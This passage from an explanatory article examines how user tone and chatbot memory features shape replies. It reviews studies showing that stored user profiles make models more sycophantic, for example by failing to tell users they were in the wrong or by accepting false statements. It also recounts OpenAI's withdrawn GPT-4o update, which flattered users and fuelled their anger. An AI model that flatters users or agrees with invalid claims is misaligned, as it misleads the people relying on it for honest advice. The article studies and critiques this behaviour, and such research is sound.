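The search takes about four and a half seconds because the tool uses an alphabetical index of the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document isn't necessarily a cause of the reply. Polite phrases are also harder to trace because they consist of common words. The second step would probably drop "I hope this helps" in favour of a technical phrase. Even if it didn't, the phrase must occur in so many documents that seeing ten of them would tell us little. An effect on accuracy gives the tool even less text to search for, since the answer may be a single letter.

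Traces also have to be compared with the makeup of the training data, or a small training stage can seem unimportant. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on the moral reasoning of the largest OLMo 2 model and found that 96.4% of the documents retrieved for English answers came from pretraining and only 2.8% from post-training. But by Liu and colleagues' count, post-training supplied 1.7 million of the 3.2 billion training documents, or about 0.05%. Its share of the retrieved documents was therefore about 50 times its share of the training documents.

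*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for the training data that influences how models express confidence, another feature of style. For pretraining data, it uses an existing index of the Dolma 1.7 collection. Only part of OLMo 2's data came from that collection, and its web pages came from elsewhere, so the search can miss documents that the model learned from.

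A method that doesn't depend on exact wording may suit tone better. Yang and colleagues scored training datasets by how strongly they activated a sycophancy direction. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were collections of example replies for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers could score datasets with the impoliteness direction from Olmo 3 in the same way, and look for those in which rude requests and poor answers occur together. They would still have to retrain a model without those datasets to show that the datasets contribute to the effect of tone.

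### The missing experiment

To find the cause, somebody would have to pretrain small models on requests and answers in which only the role of politeness differs. A language model could rewrite the requests as politely or rudely as needed while keeping their content, as in the study of real ChatGPT messages in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*. Four versions of the text would be enough to distinguish the explanations. The table shows which tone each explanation predicts will get more correct answers:

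| Training text | Familiar wording | Better answers | Social norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite requests get the correct answers | No difference | Polite | Polite |
| Rude requests get the correct answers | No difference | Rude | Polite |
| No link, but polite requests are much more common | Polite | No difference | Polite |
| No link, but rude requests are much more common | Rude | No difference | Polite |

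The first two versions would contain equal numbers of polite and rude requests. The predictions for social norms assume that the rest of the pretraining text, such as stories and news, stays the same in all four versions. If more than one explanation is true, the results would be a mixture, but the differences between the rows would still show how much each contributes.

The experiment is feasible. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 processors, so five runs of each version would take ten days at most on the same hardware. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens that could supply the text. The collection's developers used it to train the original OLMo-1B.

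A model of this size is too small for the hard exams used in the tone experiments. OLMo-1B scored 34.5% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. It scored 58.1% on an easier set, which leaves room for tone to raise or lower the score. Models trained on 20 billion tokens would probably do worse, so it would help to record the probability of the correct answer as well as whether the model chose it, as Gonen and colleagues did. All the models should then get the same post-training and be tested again, because an effect barely visible in a base model may be much larger in the assistant.

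## Memory between conversations: what carries over

A chatbot normally starts each conversation afresh, unless a memory feature copies in text from an earlier one. That text could carry over some effects of the user's tone, but researchers have mostly tested whether memory makes a model agree with the user more.

### Notes, summaries, searches and settings

Saved notes are the simplest kind of memory. ChatGPT has had them since April 2024. At first it needed a strong cue to write one, such as the user saying "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Claude now saves notes under separate topics during a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences among the things Claude remembers, so Claude can save a user's manner without being asked.

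ChatGPT also keeps a summary of each user, which a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has updated from past chats since April 2025. OpenAI expanded the process in 2026. It is meant to pick up users' preferences, including instructions about how ChatGPT should respond.

Both products can also retrieve old messages. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude searches past chats when the user asks about them, and the search appears in the conversation.

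OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes controls that let users adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, and these settings apply to new chats too. Users can also choose a ready-made personality, such as Friendly, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI gives sample replies to a user who asks whether they are overthinking a message that has gone unanswered for an hour. The Friendly reply starts "Probably. But that's not a moral failing", and the Efficient one starts "You are assuming intent from silence." Both give much the same advice. OpenAI adds that a saved memory can override a personality, for example if it records a preference for serious and professional responses. This is the clearest statement in the companies' documents that a stored note can change the tone of later chats.

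Stored information reaches the model as text. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues describe the usual design in *PersistBench* (2026), relying partly on system prompts that outsiders have extracted from commercial products:

prompt = stored notes + new question

How much tone carries over depends on which text the software copies. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported that the history ChatGPT carried over left out the model's own replies, which made him less worried about bad context spreading to the next chat. In the experiments on Gemma, the model's own distressed replies made further distress more likely. Leaving out those replies would prevent them from having that effect in the next chat. OpenAI has since redesigned the feature, so ChatGPT may no longer leave them out.

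### The note "prefers blunt answers"

Suppose a user spends Monday fixing a spreadsheet with a chatbot and types things like "Wrong. Shorter." and "Stop apologising, give me the formula." The memory software writes a note: "prefers blunt answers". On Thursday, the same user opens a new chat and politely asks whether a letter to a sick colleague sounds right. The model receives:

1. the developer's standing instructions
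2. the note, "prefers blunt answers"
3. the polite new message

The new conversation doesn't contain Monday's messages or any sign of irritation. If the reply is short and critical, the cause is the note, which works more like an instruction than like a tone. The experiments on answer length also mixed tone with instruction when their rude prompts asked for brevity, but here the software has turned the tone into an instruction.

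The note may also be wrong. The user could have been in a hurry on Monday, or could want blunt answers about formulas but not about letters. The note can be slow to disappear, because a user who gets blunt replies has no reason to complain about long ones, so nothing in later chats contradicts it.

After the same conversation, different software might have saved "gets frustrated by mistakes", which could make the model apologise more on Thursday, or it might have saved only the name of the spreadsheet. A rude conversation therefore has no fixed effect on the next one, even if the model's reaction to each note is perfectly predictable.

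### Training on chats, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies can also train models on users' chats, which is separate from memory and has its own setting. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Training changes the weights of a later model for everyone who uses it, while a saved note affects one user, and only when it is included in the context.

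In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fuelling anger is close to the mirroring found in the experiments on mood, so tone and agreement seem to have shifted together in this case.

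OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

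OpenAI blamed memory less than the other causes. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", but had no evidence of a broad increase. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures, so it's hard to know how much each cause contributed. Its pre-launch tests wouldn't have settled the question either, because none of the required checks tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it.

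### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested memory more directly. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had a single continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then used these histories in a test of personal advice. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones where the forum had decided that they had. ChatGPT rewrote the stories so that any student could plausibly have sent them, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and agreed with the majority of three human raters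 81.5% of the time.

Five models answered each question under four conditions:

- with no context
- after unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations, as long as the participant's history
- after the participant's real history
- with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history

These are the rates without context and the changes, in percentage points, with the participant's history or profile:

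| Model | No context | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. The increases differ widely, partly because GPT 4.1 Mini had little room to rise. Calculated from the starting rates and the increases, the share of replies that found fault with the user fell by between half and two thirds in each model when a profile was added: from 70% without context to about 25% for Gemini, from 64% to 31% for Claude, and from 27% to 11% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

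I'd be careful with the exact numbers. They come from a regression with extra terms for gender, politics and how well the model understood the participant's personality. As the published equation is written, the main figure applies to participants who were neither men nor liberals (only eight of the 38) and whom the model understood neither well nor badly. The extra terms weren't significant, so the average over all participants may be close to that figure, but it could differ.

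It's also unclear whether the profiles themselves caused the increase. Jain and colleagues inserted them with an instruction to personalise the answer, which they didn't include with the real histories. They suggest this instruction may matter more than the information in the profiles. Giving the model the same instruction with an empty profile would have shown how much the instruction contributed.

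Llama 4 Scout, the model with the opposite pattern, wrote gibberish in some long contexts, such as answering a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". The researchers excluded those contexts, which were 38% of the real histories and 55% of the unrelated ones. A model that fails this often may also lose track of the question in milder ways, and not criticise the user for that reason. One sign of this is that its sycophancy also rose by 15 points after the unrelated conversations, which contained nothing about the user, compared with 9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain and colleagues think profiles may have had no effect on Llama because it is bad at writing them.

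GPT 5.1 is the more encouraging exception, since neither histories nor profiles changed it significantly. It was the newest of the five models and the least affected, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Jain and colleagues also point out that other ways of personalising might still affect GPT 5.1.

Agreement with political views followed a different pattern. Participants rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Having the history in context made no significant difference on average for either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini. But ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model inferred the participant's politics very accurately than when it could not infer them at all. This kind of agreement requires information about the user's views, which a model doesn't need in order to spare someone's feelings.

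### From preference data to profiles

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for pressure towards agreement in preference data, automatic grading and memory. Because agreeing with somebody who is right isn't sycophancy, they first classified the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Their automatic grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

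For preference data, they compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were:

gap = share of pairs where the preferred reply is more agreeable − share where it is less agreeable

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
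| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. Like Yang and colleagues' results, this weakens the idea that human raters simply teach models to flatter.

The study's own breakdown makes me less sure about Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid claims about morals and relationships, the cases where a friend ought to object. The corresponding figures were 14.5 and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and 4.1 and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The effect also looks "weak" partly because there were many ties. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, raters in the first two datasets chose it about 59% of the time, and a model trained on thousands of pairs could learn that preference. The study didn't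 train any models on these datasets to test this.

Developers often have a language model use a written rubric to score replies during training. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, this way. They picked 20 values that were likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

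After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values. The difference is only three points, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values, while results for 20 randomly chosen values were mixed. So training a model to be kind and harmonious can make it agree more as a side effect, at least if the rubric describes kindness badly. Steering Claude towards "loving" had a similar effect.

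The memory experiment used 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from the model on behalf of a particular invented person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put different material before the message and measured the change in inappropriate agreement:

| Material before the user's message | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then the person's long conversation | +3.53 |
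| Matching profile, then a long science and maths conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| Long science and maths conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Someone else's profile had little effect, so having just any profile in the context isn't enough to cause the increase. This is evidence that the instruction to personalise doesn't explain all of Jain and colleagues' result.

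The effect was weaker when about 32,000 tokens of conversation came between the profile and the question. Science and maths text alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points, while the same text with the profile raised it by 2.42. The profile therefore added 3.87 points, a little over half of the original 6.97. In a product that puts the notes at the start of the context, their influence may be strongest in the first few messages of a new chat. If so, the curt user's note would most affect the short questions that people open a new chat to ask.

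The matching profile has a built-in advantage because the researchers wrote each message for the person whose profile it was. A real user's notes would often have nothing to do with the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and don't offer 6.97 as an estimate for real products. That figure is also much smaller than the increases Jain and colleagues found. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose sycophancy rose by 45 points in one and by less than 21.4 in the other. The studies used different questions, profiles and definitions of sycophancy, so a single figure for the effect of memory wouldn't mean much.

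Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 14.0% of the messages that signalled the user was open to disagreement and 34.2% of those that signalled the user wasn't. That difference of 20 points is nearly three times the effect of the profile. The two groups contain different messages, though, so they may differ in their claims as well as their tone. Some messages also used hostility or flattery to win agreement, but the set is a poor tool for comparing tones because two automatic judges found the intended tactic to be the dominant one in only 23% of a sample.

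### Memory systems under test

Jain and Bhattacharjee and their colleagues gave the models ready-made profiles. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested four complete memory systems, which store a user's past dialogues and retrieve parts of them for each question. The simplest looks up passages, and the others also organise or summarise what they store. The test has 1,700 questions about 20 users, and some of them invite the model to accept a false statement or to take the user's side in a moral or social dilemma. A score of 100 means that the model always resisted:

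| Model | False statements, no memory | With memory | Dilemmas, no memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 37.8–44.4 | 83.4 | 43.4–51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 55.8–62.0 | 87.8 | 56.2–67.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.4 | 52.1–59.8 | 94.0 | 49.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.6 | 40.8–56.9 | 91.8 | 55.4–60.6 |

Every memory system lowered resistance in every model. A language model wrote the questions to exploit the users' profiles, so the drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use.

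The systems also retrieved notes that had nothing to do with the question. One user in the test often talks about cooking, and one question for that user is about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two protocols for web pages. On questions like this, GPT-4o mini's score for avoiding unnecessary personal references fell from 99.9 without memory to between 38 and 78 with it. Hu and colleagues found that each token of the retrieved notes received more than twice as much of the models' attention as each token of the question. This fits the scores, though it doesn't prove that the notes influenced the answers. A note that a user wants blunt answers about spreadsheets could easily be retrieved in a chat about a sick colleague.

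Hu and colleagues also compared the words that the models used to answer the sycophancy questions with and without memory. With memory, the replies contained more words that the researchers call agreement-oriented or deferential, such as "really", "might" and "especially". They conclude that memory makes the tone more affirming. This is the only result in the four studies that concerns tone itself, and the evidence for it is weak. "Might" expresses uncertainty as often as politeness, and "especially" is an ordinary word in an answer tailored to somebody ("especially since you have children"). The stored dialogues were personal conversations about things like hobbies and relationships, so the models could also have picked up some of their chatty style. Human ratings of how deferential the replies sounded would have been more convincing than word counts.

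In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 memories and a question that deserved a neutral, factual answer. A model failed if it bent its answer towards the user's stored beliefs, identity or claimed expertise. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and three models failed on every item. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%.

These rates are high partly because of the scoring. Each model answered three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the item. If every answer had the same independent probability *p* of being bad, the failure rate would be:

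1 − (1 − *p*)³

A failure rate of 97.8% then corresponds to *p* = 0.72, and GPT-5.2's 59% to *p* = 0.26. If some items are much harder than others, the share of bad answers would be higher than *p*, but no higher than the failure rate. So the typical model gave a bad answer between 72% and 98% of the time.

That's still very high, but Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find the items most likely to make models fail, then kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search. The benchmark shows that these failures are easy to provoke in nearly all models, but not how often users encounter them. Failures dropped substantially when the researchers disabled the memories, so the questions alone weren't responsible.

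It is hard to reduce this sycophancy without losing the benefits of memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested one filter that passed on only memories that closely resembled the question. At its strictest, it cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but it raised the failure rate on questions that required a memory from 20% to 97%. Having another model select the relevant memories left sycophancy nearly unchanged. This makes sense because a user's belief about a subject is relevant to a question about it, so selecting for relevance would keep it. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their fixes.

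### Whether the tone itself carries over

Nearly all of these results measure agreement rather than tone. Jain and colleagues used a judge that disregarded how a reply sounded, and they leave style, tone and affect to future work.

None of the four studies varied the tone of the earlier conversations while keeping their content the same, so they can't show whether a rude history makes the model's answers in a new chat colder, or a warm one makes them friendlier. Single-session experiments, such as the PLUM study, don't answer this either, because the model could read the rude messages. A short note preserves almost none of the wording, so the model has little to copy.

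A direct test could have a simulated user work through the same tasks twice, once politely and once rudely, while the memory software writes notes each time. Both versions of the user would then open a new chat and send the same neutral request, and researchers would score the replies separately for length, mood and agreement with the user. They should also repeat the test after removing every remark about the user's manner from the notes. If the replies still differed, something else in the notes would be responsible, possibly a longer record of things that went wrong in the rude user's chats.

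Another version could give the model the full text of the old chats instead of the notes. If only the full text made a difference, the effect would depend on the chats' original wording. If only the notes made a difference, the effect would come from the software's description of the user, and changing the instructions for writing notes might be enough to prevent it.

### Editing and deleting memories

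A user who finds "prefers blunt answers" in the memory settings can correct or delete it. Claude applies a corrected topic to every conversation from then on, while changes in ChatGPT may not take effect everywhere right away.

Deleting a rude chat is usually not enough to remove what was saved from it. Anthropic says that notes stay when the user deletes the conversation they came from, and a saved memory in ChatGPT can also remain after its chat is deleted. If the user deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT may draw on the chat again. OpenAI therefore advises deleting the saved memory, the chat where the information first came up, and any other source that contains it, such as a file or a connected app. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

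Some controls do less than a user might expect:

| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references | The original source |
| ChatGPT: turning memory off | Stops personalisation from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Claude: pausing memory | Stops using and adding notes | The existing notes |
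| Claude: resetting memory | Permanently deletes all notes | Past chats |

The user may not find the note, because ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some details and the list of sources under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. The user can check by asking the same question a few times, to allow for chance, in a temporary chat without personalisation or an incognito chat in Claude. If the answers there are much gentler, memory or a style setting is probably the reason for the difference.

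If a company has already trained a model on the Monday chat, none of these controls will undo that, although one chat among millions is unlikely to have made a noticeable difference. For the curt user, editing the memory may work better than deleting it. A memory that reads "Prefers short answers about spreadsheets" would keep the formula answers brief without encouraging harsh comments on the letter.
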